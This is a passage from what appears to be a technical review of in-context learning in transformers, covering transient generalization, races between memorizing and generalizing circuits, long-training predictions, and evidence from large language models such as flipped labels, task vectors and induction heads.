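$$\big(\lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c\rVert^2 + \varepsilon\big)\,\lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c\rVert^2 + \kappa\,\lVert a \otimes d\rVert^2.$$

The starred vectors are the correct values. Copying and the hybrid strategy both need $b$ and $c$, but copying also needs $a$, while the hybrid strategy needs $d$. The product $\otimes$ combines the vectors so that a strategy works only when all its vectors are correct. The constant $\varepsilon$ makes copying slightly worse than the hybrid strategy even when all of copying's vectors are correct, and $\kappa$ penalizes a network for keeping both strategies. The vector $d$ is eight times as long as the others, which makes it slower to learn. In simulations, the model learned to copy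 and then lost the ability, but it kept the ability when $\varepsilon$ was set to zero.

Singh and colleagues built the sharing and the competition into this model, so the transience it reproduces isn't independent evidence for their explanation. But the model led to a prediction that could have failed. If copying became as accurate as the hybrid strategy, copying should last, because it is faster to learn. They suspected that copying was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different drawings of the same character, so they put the exact query image in the prompt. Copying then persisted until the end of training. It also persisted in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs, although copying fades so slowly in networks of that size that it hadn't disappeared completely in the comparison run either.

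The details may not all carry over to other networks. In one of the two-layer networks with MLPs that Singh and colleagues trained, copying faded and later returned. They concentrated on networks without MLPs partly because such results made it hard to tell which strategy was final.

### Transience without induction heads

Induction heads can't explain transience in general. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that transience also occurs in their urn task, where their one-layer transformer never learns an induction head. They argue that earlier circuit-based accounts apply only to particular settings, unlike their own account, which is based on a trade-off between loss and complexity.

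The urn result rules out the induction head as a universal cause, but a simpler circuit could still be involved. For urns, a network only needs to average the context and process the result. The two unigram circuits that Gibson and colleagues traced do this, one to generalize and the other to retrieve a stored chain. A one-layer network trained on urns might keep the same averaging step throughout training and change only how its MLP uses the average. This would resemble the shared parts in the classification task, but none of these researchers has traced the circuit in such a network.

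Turnbull and Simon raise a more serious objection, because their learner can't form circuits. They used kernel regression, which predicts the answer to a new prompt by combining the answers to training prompts, weighted by a fixed measure of similarity. On in-context linear regression with 16 tasks, the learner first learned the average task, then came close to ridge regression, and finally moved towards the memorizing predictor. Their theory matched the experiments up to 50,000 training prompts, and they used it to calculate the rest of the curve.

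The order follows from the kind of function each strategy requires. Kernel regression learns simple polynomials before complicated ones. The product of the query, an example's input and that example's target is a polynomial of degree three, and summing these products over the prompt gives a rough estimate of the answer for any task. Identifying one of 16 stored tasks requires higher-degree polynomials. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the generalizing solution is approximately an unfinished version of the memorizing one. Cagnetta and Christensen likewise derived the order of the two strategies for urns without referring to any circuit.

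These more general accounts can therefore explain why a learner might generalize first and memorize later without referring to circuits, but they leave out things that circuits explain, such as which strategies a given network can learn. When Gibson and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on Markov chains, neither of the bigram phases appeared, and Singh and colleagues' one-layer network learned the hybrid strategy but never learned to copy. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues uses losses and program lengths, neither of which depends on the number of layers.

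The formula also includes the two strategies only as competitors, so it doesn't explain why data that allow the hybrid strategy make copying easier to learn. Wurgaft and colleagues leave reconciling their account with work on mechanisms to future research.

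## Interventions and long runs: formation speed, model size and lasting generalization

If strategies compete to form first inside a network, slowing one of them should change which one the network uses, even if both would end up as accurate as before. Nguyen and Reddy use this kind of competition to explain whether a network copies a label or recalls it. They analysed the training of a simplified one-layer transformer in the limit of very small steps, and found that the outcome depends on the relative rates at which the network learns the two solutions. Wurgaft and colleagues single out this theory as an account of how transience arises, but note that it assumes that the strategies compete.

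A difference in speed could still be a by-product of something else, such as a difference in complexity. One way to check is to change only how fast a single circuit forms, as Gibson and colleagues did for Markov chains.

### Slowing one circuit and helping the other

Networks trained on Markov chains first predict from unigram frequencies. With few chains they then memorize, and with many they form an induction head. To locate the boundary, Gibson and colleagues measured how much of the second layer's attention falls on positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current state. They counted a network as having an induction head if this share rose above 0.45 at any time in 10,000 steps, and found that this starts to happen at about 94 chains.

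Near the boundary, networks usually formed either a full induction head or none. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, and the networks differed only in random seed. Some formed the head early, while others still had none after 50,000 steps.

They explain this by supposing that the network's prediction mixes the outputs of two circuits. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the probabilities that the circuits give to the correct next state. The network gives it

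$$\hat p = \theta\, p_a + (1-\theta)\, p_b .$$

Training raises the weight $\theta$ whenever circuit $a$ predicts better than circuit $b$. But the training signal that reaches circuit $a$ is proportional to $\theta$, and the signal that reaches circuit $b$ to $1-\theta$. At $\theta = 0.9$, circuit $a$ gets nine times as much signal as circuit $b$. If $\theta$ adjusts faster than the circuits do, a circuit with a small early lead can end up with most of the weight, even if the other would eventually have predicted better. This is only an intuition, and the number 94 doesn't follow from it.

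It does imply that the threshold should move when the speeds change. Gibson and colleagues first slowed the formation of the induction head. They scaled down the part of the gradient that trains the first layer to attend to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size, without changing how the network computes its predictions. They also trained for ten times as long, so that the head still had time to form. The threshold roughly doubled. The rest of the circuit learned at its normal speed, so the head as a whole was probably delayed by less than a factor of ten.

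In the other experiment, they made memorizing easier. The network learned a separate vector for each chain, and the second MLP received the vector of the chain that had produced the sequence. The network no longer had to infer which chain that was, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

Both changes were fairly specific to their targets. Supplying the identity didn't affect how fast the induction head formed when there were many chains, and slowing the head didn't affect how fast networks memorized when there were few chains. Each threshold estimate comes from only four seeds, but the twofold and tenfold shifts are large.

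### Can loss and complexity explain these results?

Supplying the chain's identity had the larger effect, but it is the less informative experiment because it doesn't distinguish the account of Wurgaft and colleagues from a race. A memorizing predictor that is given the chain's identity is simpler than one that has to infer it, and more accurate, especially at the start of a sequence. Their log-odds formula depends on both simplicity and accuracy, so it would also predict a shift towards memorizing and a higher threshold.

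Slowing the gradient moves the threshold without changing any quantity in the formula. The memorizing and generalizing predictors stay the same, as do their losses and program lengths. The longer training can't explain the shift either, because the threshold depends on whether an induction head ever appears, and extra time can only help it appear.

The derivation by Wurgaft and colleagues allows the prior to depend on the training algorithm as well as the architecture, so a circuit that learns slowly could count as less probable beforehand. But they estimate the prior by compressing Python code, and the compressed length doesn't reflect how slowly a circuit learns. Speed would have to enter through refitted constants, and "complexity" would then partly mean speed.

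Loss alone gives a reason for some threshold to exist. Gibson and colleagues calculated the losses of the ideal predictors and found that unigram retrieval gets worse as the number of chains grows, because a short sequence is no longer enough to identify the chain that produced it. Its loss eventually rises above that of bigram inference, which may well help explain why networks trained on many chains tend to use the induction head. But this crossing can't explain why the boundary moves when the head learns more slowly.

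At the boundary, the formula gives memorizing a weight of one half, which describes a network that blends the two predictors equally. But near 94 chains, Gibson and colleagues found two kinds of network among their 64 seeds. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the weight to the blend inside individual networks, so reinterpreting it as the share of seeds that memorize would change what it measures.

The formula was built for a choice between two predictors that use the same statistics, but the boundary near 94 chains separates a unigram memorizer from a bigram generalizer. A version with all four rules might put that boundary in roughly the right place, though it would still need a source of randomness to explain why one setting has two outcomes. The formula is better suited to the later shift from the induction head back to memorizing, which is gradual and passes through blends of the two.

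### Wider networks

Park and colleagues changed the size of the network. In their standard transformer, which represents each state by a vector of 64 numbers, bigram inference appeared with about 64 or more chains. With vectors four times as long, it appeared only with 1,024 or more, so the wider network needed about 16 times as many chains to generalize.

A wider network can surely implement bigram inference if a narrow one can. Park and colleagues conclude that the retrieval rules appear relatively sooner in a wide network, which has more room to store transition matrices, and crowd out bigram inference. This is another race explanation, but the researchers infer the speeds from the outcome rather than manipulating them.

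Every network got the same amount of computation, estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A network four times as wide has roughly 16 times as many weights, so it got about a sixteenth of the training steps. A shorter run normally leaves less time for memorizing, but the wide network still memorized more, so its preference for memorizing can't be due to longer training.

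Kirsch and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had reported the opposite. They trained transformers to classify scrambled images of handwritten digits from examples in the prompt, and found that the larger ones learned a general method. Park and colleagues got a similar result on Markov chains when they trained all their networks for 10,000 steps. But when they compared networks at equal computation, the small ones generalized more reliably. They therefore say the earlier finding is confounded, since large networks learn more per step.

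That may be right, but Park and colleagues tested it on their own task, not on the digits. "Confounded" is also too strong, because the difference depends on what one holds fixed. Equal steps is the fair comparison for someone with limited data, and equal computation is fair for someone with limited hardware.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained all their networks for 100,000 steps, regardless of width, and still found that the wider ones memorized more. Their runs were ten times as long as those in Park and colleagues' equal-step comparison, and they widened only the MLP. Perhaps width speeds up the whole sequence of strategies. A wide network would then reach the generalizing rule during a short run, while a narrow one lagged behind, but would already have moved on to memorizing by the end of a long run.

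A uniform speed-up can't fully explain the effect of width. It would make a wide network pass through bigram inference sooner, but with a few hundred chains, Park and colleagues' wide network skipped it. Width must therefore help memorizing more than it helps generalizing.

In the log-odds formula, width affects $\beta$, the exponent that sets how strongly complexity counts. Wurgaft and colleagues found that $\beta$ falls as the MLP gets wider, and they describe the fall as exponential. They list only three widths (32, 256 and 512 units), which is weak evidence for a particular curve. They also fit $\beta$ separately at each width, so the formula describes the effect of width but doesn't predict it.

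### Which part of the network grows

Model size is a poor variable because enlarging different parts of a network can have opposite effects. In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the handwritten characters from the early experiments. Their 12-layer transformers were better than their 4-layer ones at copying labels from the prompt, but somewhat worse at recalling labels stored in their weights.

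Chen and colleagues then enlarged the part of the network that turns each image into a vector, so that the vector had 512 numbers instead of 64. An extra layer compressed the vector back to 64 numbers before it reached the transformer, so the transformer was no bigger. Copying almost disappeared and recall improved greatly. They speculate that a sufficiently informative image vector lets the network answer without using the prompt. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' earlier finding that copying is more common when characters are hard to recognize.

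Chen and colleagues also looked at how the networks represent the query image. Networks that recalled well formed a separate cluster of representations for each character, while networks that copied well separated the representations by the label that the prompt had given the character. Standard transformers rarely did both. Chen and colleagues suspected that the two kinds of information interfered with each other, so they built a network that encodes the prompt and the query along separate paths and combines them only at the end. It copied and recalled well under training conditions where standard transformers did only one.

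Some of the competition therefore comes from the architecture, and a different design could remove it. But this works for characters because the two tests use different prompts, one with the answer in the context and one without. For an unfamiliar urn, the memorizing and generalizing predictors give different answers to the same prompt, and no arrangement of pathways can make a network give both.

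### Fewer states and different tokens

The data can change which strategy a network learns even when the number of tasks stays the same. When Park and colleagues trained networks on chains with two states instead of ten, bigram inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. They attribute this to two-state chains being easy to store. A two-state transition matrix has only 2 free parameters, while a ten-state matrix has 90.

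The result is less bad for generalization than it sounds. A two-state chain is defined by only two probabilities, so with 2,048 random chains stored, a new chain typically lies about 0.01 from one of them. A network that retrieves the nearest stored chains should therefore do nearly as well on new chains as one that infers them from scratch. This doesn't hold for ten-state chains, which are defined by 90 probabilities, because a new chain has no such close neighbour.

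Park and colleagues also changed the tokens so that each one stood for a transition instead of a state. They needed 100 tokens for the transitions and 10 for the first state of a sequence. The network could then count transitions by counting tokens. Unigram retrieval, which normally comes before bigram retrieval in networks that memorize, disappeared.

A trade-off between loss and complexity explains this well. The new tokens carry the same information, so the best possible loss is unchanged, but bigram retrieval no longer needs an extra attention step. Unigram retrieval has a higher loss and is no longer simpler. This explanation works only if complexity is measured for this network and these tokens, because a rule's complexity depends on how the data are presented. A race between the strategies explains the result equally well, because bigram retrieval no longer requires an attention head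 to form first.

### Does generalization last?

Wurgaft and colleagues say they have used the relative distance to refute Raventós and colleagues' claim that, above the diversity threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression.

Suppose the two predictors are 1 unit apart. At some point in training, a network is 0.5 from the generalizing predictor and 1.1 from the memorizing one, which gives a relative distance of 0.2. Later it is 0.4 from the first and 0.8 from the second. It has moved closer to the generalizing predictor, as Raventós and colleagues would observe, but its relative distance has risen to 0.3. In regression with 64 tasks, the absolute distance to ridge regression fell for a while and then began to grow. Wurgaft and colleagues think such a turning point probably exists for every number of tasks they examined, but that reaching it takes much longer training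 when there are more tasks.

This isn't a refutation, because the numbers of tasks don't match. Raventós and colleagues found the threshold above 16,000 tasks, or above 2,000 in a smaller transformer. Wurgaft and colleagues saw the drift at 256 and 512 tasks, and none of their runs had more than 4,096. They treat the threshold as reached when generalization survives a run of 100,000 steps, which is a less strict test than the reversal Raventós and colleagues looked for. Thresholds differ between networks, so theirs may be lower, but they didn't locate it in the same way.

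Wurgaft and colleagues saw the drift at 256 and 512 tasks, and none of their runs had more than 4,096. They treat the threshold as reached when a network still generalizes after a run of 100,000 steps, which is a looser test than the reversal Raventós and colleagues looked for. Thresholds differ between networks, so theirs may be lower, but the two groups located the threshold in different ways.

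Some of the urn runs also levelled off well short of full memorization, so a network that drifts toward memorization need not reach it. If a curve can level off at 0.7, it could perhaps also level off at 0.3, and that network would keep behaving mostly like the generalizing predictor.

### The time to transience

The log-odds formula does make a definite prediction about how long generalization lasts. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the step at which the two predictors are equally probable:

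$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Adding tasks changes both terms in ways that delay the switch, and the exponent, which is larger than 1, magnifies the effect. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predict that doubling the number of tasks more than doubles the time to transience.

They tested this on urns with 8 colours. For up to 128 urns, 100,000 training steps were enough, but they trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. As predicted, the time to transience grew faster than the number of urns. But at the two highest diversities where they observed transience, the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than the formula implies, so generalization lasted longer than predicted.

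The formula also does not fully refute Raventós and colleagues. When there are so many tasks that the two predictors give almost the same output, $\Delta L$ is close to zero and $N^*$ becomes enormous. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the time can approach infinity and that generalization would then persist however long the training. It is still disputed whether learning changes direction at some number of tasks, or whether the switch just comes later and later until training can no longer reach it.

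### Annealing

These long runs used annealing, or lowering the learning rate as training goes on. Wurgaft and colleagues tried it to remedy the early levelling-off, by analogy with a classical result on random search: reducing the randomness slowly makes the search much more likely to end at the best solution. A high learning rate keeps the weights fluctuating, which may prevent the model from settling on the memorizing solution.

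They lowered the learning rate in proportion to one over the square root of the step number. In regression, this worked when the learning rate warmed up over the first 500 steps, but failed when the warm-up took 5,000. In longer runs, the networks levelled off again. A network that follows the predicted curve memorizes sooner, which hurts generalization to new tasks.

Annealing also makes the long runs harder to interpret. Under this schedule, the sum of the learning rates grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If a network needed ten times as much total adjustment to memorize a longer list, it would take a hundred times as many steps. The schedule could therefore cause part of the faster-than-proportional growth, and the fitted $\alpha$ could include that effect.

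### A limit near 7,000 chains

Gibson and colleagues propose a second threshold, above which a network never memorizes. For different numbers of chains, they measured the wait between the sudden drop in loss that marks the induction head and the first moment when the training loss falls below that of bigram inference. Only a network that has memorized something about its training chains can get below that line. They fitted the waiting times with a curve of the form

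$$\text{wait} \propto (D_2 - D)^{-2}, \qquad D_2 \approx 7{,}000.$$

If we ignore a linear term in the fit, the wait before a network memorizes should be 4 times as long at 4,000 chains as at 1,000, 36 times as long at 6,000, and 3,600 times as long at 6,900. At 7,000 the fitted wait becomes infinite, but nobody has observed a network that never memorizes at that number of chains.

A separate estimate came out at about 5,000 chains. Gibson and colleagues compared the network with bigram inference on each training chain and counted a chain as memorized if the network's loss was lower by more than 0.001. They chose this margin because networks trained on an unlimited supply of chains, which have nothing to memorize, show chance differences of about that size. The share of memorized chains rose along an S-shaped curve during training. Above roughly 256 chains, the curves levelled off before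 reaching 100%, and the final share fell steadily as the number of chains grew. The estimate is the point where a straight line through these final shares reaches zero.

A rough count makes a capacity limit plausible. The two-layer transformer, with vectors of 64 numbers, has about 91,000 weights. A list of 1,024 chains contains about 92,000 free numbers, and a list of 7,000 contains 630,000, which the network can hardly store accurately.

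In the simplified network with an adjustable task vector, removing one hidden layer from the MLP that turns the task vector into a prediction lowered the threshold about tenfold. Changing the MLP that encodes the pairs of states made almost no difference. Lengthening the task vector raised the threshold roughly exponentially until the vector was long enough to hold a full transition matrix. The bottleneck therefore seems to be looking up a stored chain, not recognizing it. But each run lasted at most 400,000 steps, so it is hard to tell whether a network can't memorize or just needs more training.

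Limited storage alone would not stop a network from memorizing. A network with room for 500 chains could store half of a list of 1,000, a tenth of 5,000 and a twentieth of 10,000. The share would keep falling but never reach zero, and the network's training loss would always be slightly lower than that of pure bigram inference. For the share to reach zero, longer lists must make the network stop storing chains it has room for. That could happen, since each chain appears less often in a longer list and is harder to tell from the others, but the straight line is based on that assumption and isn't evidence for it.

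### Runs that would separate the claims

The three groups measure different events. Raventós and colleagues check whether the distance to ridge regression is shrinking, Wurgaft and colleagues check when the relative distance passes one half, and Gibson and colleagues check when the training loss first drops below that of the generalizing rule. A network that has stored 50 chains out of 5,000 may already count as memorizing under Gibson and colleagues' test while its relative distance is still close to zero.

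| Source | Prediction for very long training | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | Above the threshold, the network keeps approaching ridge regression | Runs of up to 2 million steps, in a small transformer |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | The network memorizes eventually, after a time that grows faster than the number of tasks and can approach infinity | Urn runs of up to 10 million steps, with at most 512 urns |
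| Gibson and colleagues | The network memorizes eventually below about 7,000 chains and never above | A map up to 1,024 chains and 1 million steps, and a fitted curve of waiting times |

The longest runs provide little evidence about capacity, because a list of 512 urns with 8 colours contains only 3,584 free numbers, while the MLP in that network alone has more than 30,000 weights. The network has ample room to store the list, so Gibson and colleagues would also expect it to memorize the list eventually. The two accounts make different predictions only for lists too large for the network to store.

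Training a network on 10,000 chains for a very long time would test the limit near 7,000. If the training loss fell below that of bigram inference, the limit would be wrong for that network. Otherwise the result would be inconclusive, because the network might still switch strategies later.

Waiting times below the limit would be more useful. If the wait at 1,000 chains were 100,000 steps, the fitted curve would give a wait of 3.6 million steps at 6,000 chains, which is shorter than the longest urn run. A smooth curve without a limit would not be expected to rise steeply at that point. Repeating the measurement with a deeper second MLP would test the proposed cause, because if it is right, the steep part of the curve should move to much longer lists.

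To test why ordinary networks fail to memorize long lists of tasks, one could start from a network that has already memorized as many as it can. One could first train a network on 10,000 chains with their identities supplied, as in the speed experiment, then gradually withdraw the identities and continue training. If the network kept a lower training loss than bigram inference, the memorizing solution fits in the network, but ordinary training doesn't reach it. If it drifted back to bigram inference, that would favour a capacity limit. The same test would work for regression with 32,768 tasks, starting from a network that imitates the memorizing predictor as closely as it can. Raventós and colleagues' claim, taken at its strongest, implies that further training should move this network towards ridge regression, while on Wurgaft and colleagues' account it should stay where it is or memorize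 more.

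## Large language models: how far the laboratory findings carry over

All these tests depend on a list of training tasks that the experimenter wrote. Nobody has such a list for a language model trained on web text, so researchers can't compute what the memorizing or the generalizing predictor would answer. Most have used a cruder test: they change the labels in a prompt and check whether the model's answers change too. A model that only recognizes a familiar task should answer much the same with wrong labels, while a model that works out the task from the prompt should give answers that match those labels.

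### Random, abstract and flipped labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the label of every example in a prompt with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using 16 examples per prompt. Scores were only 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels, and usually still higher than with no examples.

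Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most conditions. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text in the usual way. The examples seem to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers are possible. This resembles the hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues found in the character task, where a network used stored associations to choose among the labels in the prompt. Min and colleagues didn't trace any circuits, so the resemblance is only in the outputs.

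Random labels are a poor test of whether a model can learn from its prompt, because they contain no rule to learn. A perfect learner would ignore them and rely on what it already knew. The result was also less uniform when every label was wrong, and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Later experiments used labels that do follow a rule. The table shows the four kinds of label for the task of judging whether a film review is favourable.

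| Labels | A favourable review gets | What the model's answers reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | Recognizing and learning both help |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | A high score requires recognizing the task |
| Abstract | an arbitrary symbol, such as "1" | A high score requires learning the new labels |
| Flipped | "negative" | Recognizing and learning give opposite answers |

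*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared the first three kinds on 16 classification datasets, using models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. With random labels, accuracy barely changed with more examples or larger models. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with about 350 million weights, scored around 10 points above chance with eight examples. With abstract labels, accuracy rose steeply with both the number of examples and model size, though small models gained little from further examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones.

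Pan and colleagues call the two abilities task recognition and task learning. These correspond loosely to memorizing and generalizing, though task learning is the weaker match. A model that learns to write "1" for favourable reviews still relies on a distinction between favourable and unfavourable reviews that it learned in training. Only the category names are new, as if the colours of the balls in a familiar urn had been renamed. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an advanced form of task recognition. The curve for abstract labels was also flatter on natural language inference, the harder task of determining whether one sentence follows from another.

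Flipping the labels in a prompt's examples tests whether a model follows the examples or its prior knowledge. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 flipped examples per class but graded the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly would score 0%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Small models mostly stayed at or above 50%, so they had relied on their prior knowledge.

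Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override stored knowledge emerges with scale. Part of their argument is circular, because they class GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, as "small" on the grounds that it behaved like the small models. Its accuracy dropped only to chance. The sizes of the newer OpenAI models also weren't public. The evidence from PaLM is cleaner, because its three versions, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, had the same training data and procedure.

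The largest GPT-3 model could therefore learn an arbitrary label but couldn't reverse a familiar one. A learner with a strong prior would be expected to behave this way, because abstract labels don't conflict with that prior, while flipped labels have to outweigh a large amount of training text in which "negative" means negative. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) supports the view that labels matter. It tested flipped labels using the longest prompts that LLaMA and Falcon models could take, and the models usually did significantly worse with those labels on tasks they could do at all.

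The effect of size doesn't necessarily contradict the laboratory result that wider networks memorize more, because that result held at equal computation. Park and colleagues' larger networks generalized more when trained for the same number of steps, and PaLM's three sizes were trained on the same amount of data. Language models also grow in several ways at once, and these can have opposite effects, as Chen and colleagues found for characters. Comparing PaLM's sizes therefore can't show which kind of growth made the difference.

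### Two modes from one prior

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, derive both recognizing and learning from a single Bayesian predictor for linear regression, so the two need not be separate strategies. They assume that the training tasks come in groups. Group $m$ has a typical vector $w_m$, its tasks vary around that vector with variance $\sigma_w^2$, and its inputs have their own typical location. The predictor must infer both the group and the exact vector.

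Write $X$ for the inputs in the prompt, $y$ for their targets and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise. The predictor then uses the vector

$$\hat w = \sum_m \tilde\pi_m\,\tilde w_m, \qquad \tilde w_m = (I+\delta X^\top X)^{-1}(w_m + \delta X^\top y), \qquad \delta = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Examples change this prediction in two ways. They shift the weights $\tilde\pi_m$ towards the groups that fit best, and they move each group's centre $\tilde w_m$ towards the vector that fits the prompt. Lin and Lee call the first effect task retrieval and the second task learning. When $\delta$ is small, retrieval dominates for short prompts, and moving the centres takes more examples.

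Both laboratory predictors are special cases of the formula. If tasks don't scatter at all, $\delta$ is 0, the centres can't move, and the formula gives the memorizing predictor for a fixed list of vectors. If there is one group centred on zero, it gives ridge regression, the generalizing predictor. A prior made of narrow clumps lies between the two and is probably a more realistic picture of natural text than either.

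It can also explain why adding examples sometimes makes predictions worse before it makes them better. In an invented case with one-dimensional inputs, tasks come from two equally common groups. Slopes and inputs are both near 1 in group A and both near −1 in group B. Within each group, slopes scatter by 0.1, while inputs and labels scatter by 1. The prompt comes from an unusual task whose slope, −0.5, is closer to group B, but the prompt's inputs all equal 1, which is typical of group A.

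| Examples | Weight of group A | Predicted slope | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.94 |
| 4 | above 0.99 | 0.94 | 2.07 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.86 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | above 0.99 | −0.36 | 0.02 |

The first few inputs make the predictor more confident in the wrong group, so the error rises. The error later falls only because the centre of group A gradually moves towards the true slope.

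Lin and Lee call this rise "early ascent" and connect it with a result for GPT-3. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3's accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues had attributed such dips to the unfamiliar layout of prompts with examples, and three accuracies are too few to tell which explanation is right. A translation prompt shows the proposed mechanism more directly. It gave an English question about the colour of apples with its Korean translation, then the same question about bananas. GPT-3.5 replied in Korean that bananas are yellow, apparently because it took the task to be question answering instead of translation.

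The theory also predicts the reverse, that a model first gets better at a familiar task and then abandons it as the examples keep contradicting it. Lin and Lee tested this by giving GPT-4 examples of a biased form of addition and measuring its error against both ordinary and biased addition.

| Examples | Error against ordinary addition | Error against biased addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
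| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% |

GPT-4 treated the problems as addition when given two examples and used the biased rule when given sixteen. The same reasoning implies that random labels should eventually hurt performance, because a model given enough examples will start to fit the labels. Min and colleagues saw little harm with up to 32 examples. Lin and Lee used models that accept longer prompts and found that the error rose when they added many more examples.

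This is good evidence that the balance between recognizing and learning changes within a prompt, which the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues doesn't allow for. But Lin and Lee's derivation assumes linear tasks and a model trained perfectly on unlimited data. It predicts the direction of each effect in GPT-4 but not the number of examples at which the behaviour changes.

### Vectors that stand for a task

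Researchers have also looked inside language models for a representation of the task. In small networks trained on Markov chains, transplanting the task vector made the task recognition head retrieve a different chain. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) did a similar transplant in language models. Their prompts listed pairs, such as a country and its capital, joined by an arrow, and ended with a new item and an arrow. They ran the model with a dummy item in place of the new one and saved the residual stream at the final arrow in a middle layer. Then they ran the model on the real item without examples and inserted the saved vector at the same layer.

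Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, this procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting. Without the vector, the models reached only 10% to 20%. The vector could also override the examples. When the examples showed each letter followed by the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from a capitalization task, the model capitalized the letter 77% of the time.

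Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the information to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output on prompts that demonstrated a task. Then they shuffled the labels in new prompts, which lowered the model's accuracy, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. In GPT-J, they summed the average outputs of the 10 heads, out of 448, that did most to restore the right answer, and called the result a function vector.

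On prompts with no examples, adding this vector to GPT-J's residual stream about a third of the way through the layers raised average accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only items that the models answered correctly when given ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence that began to define a word, it produced the word's opposite 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector and 1.5% of the time without it.

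These experiments show that a compact summary of the task can control a large model's answer, which is the closest match so far between a laboratory mechanism and a language model. They don't show that the model memorized the task, because in the simplified network of Gibson and colleagues, a long enough task vector could also support generalization to new chains. Models can be expected to recognize the tasks tested, since web text is full of capitals, translations and antonyms. We still don't know how a model represents an unfamiliar task.

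It is also unclear how a language model builds the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, language models would resemble the small networks, which average encoded pairs of states. Hendel and colleagues studied only tasks with one-token answers and point out that complex tasks may need more than one vector. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) reports that language models can perform several in-context tasks at once. Yan and colleagues similarly found that a network's internal state can be a weighted mixture of task vectors.

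The function vector may be less abstract than its name suggests. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares the attention heads that make up function vectors with the heads that represent a concept in the same way across prompt formats, such as open questions and multiple choice. The two sets lie at similar depths, but the top 20 heads of each kind overlap almost nowhere. So the heads that best represent the idea of an antonym are mostly not the ones that cause the model to produce antonyms.

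### Induction heads or function vector heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning in general, even in large models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

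Every head received two scores. The induction score measures whether a head attends to the right position when a random sequence repeats itself. The function vector score measures how much a head's average output helps restore the right answer after the labels are shuffled. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% for both. But the scores are related, since the top heads for one typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other.

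This relation complicates any experiment that removes heads, because removing the best induction heads also removes some that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and removed function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads. They tested the models on 19 language tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads reduced it severely, and the difference grew with model size.

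The earlier claim relied on a different measure, how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than 345 million weights, induction heads mattered more for that measure than function vector heads did. So the two papers disagree partly because they define in-context learning differently. Induction heads help a model use a long text, for instance to repeat a name, while function vector heads help it follow a set of examples.

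The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads by their effect on answers to prompts with examples, which is nearly the ability they then tested, but selected induction heads using random sequences. They reduced this problem by selecting and testing heads on different tasks. The experiment also leaves heads that do both jobs intact, so it can't rule out a contribution from induction inside those heads.

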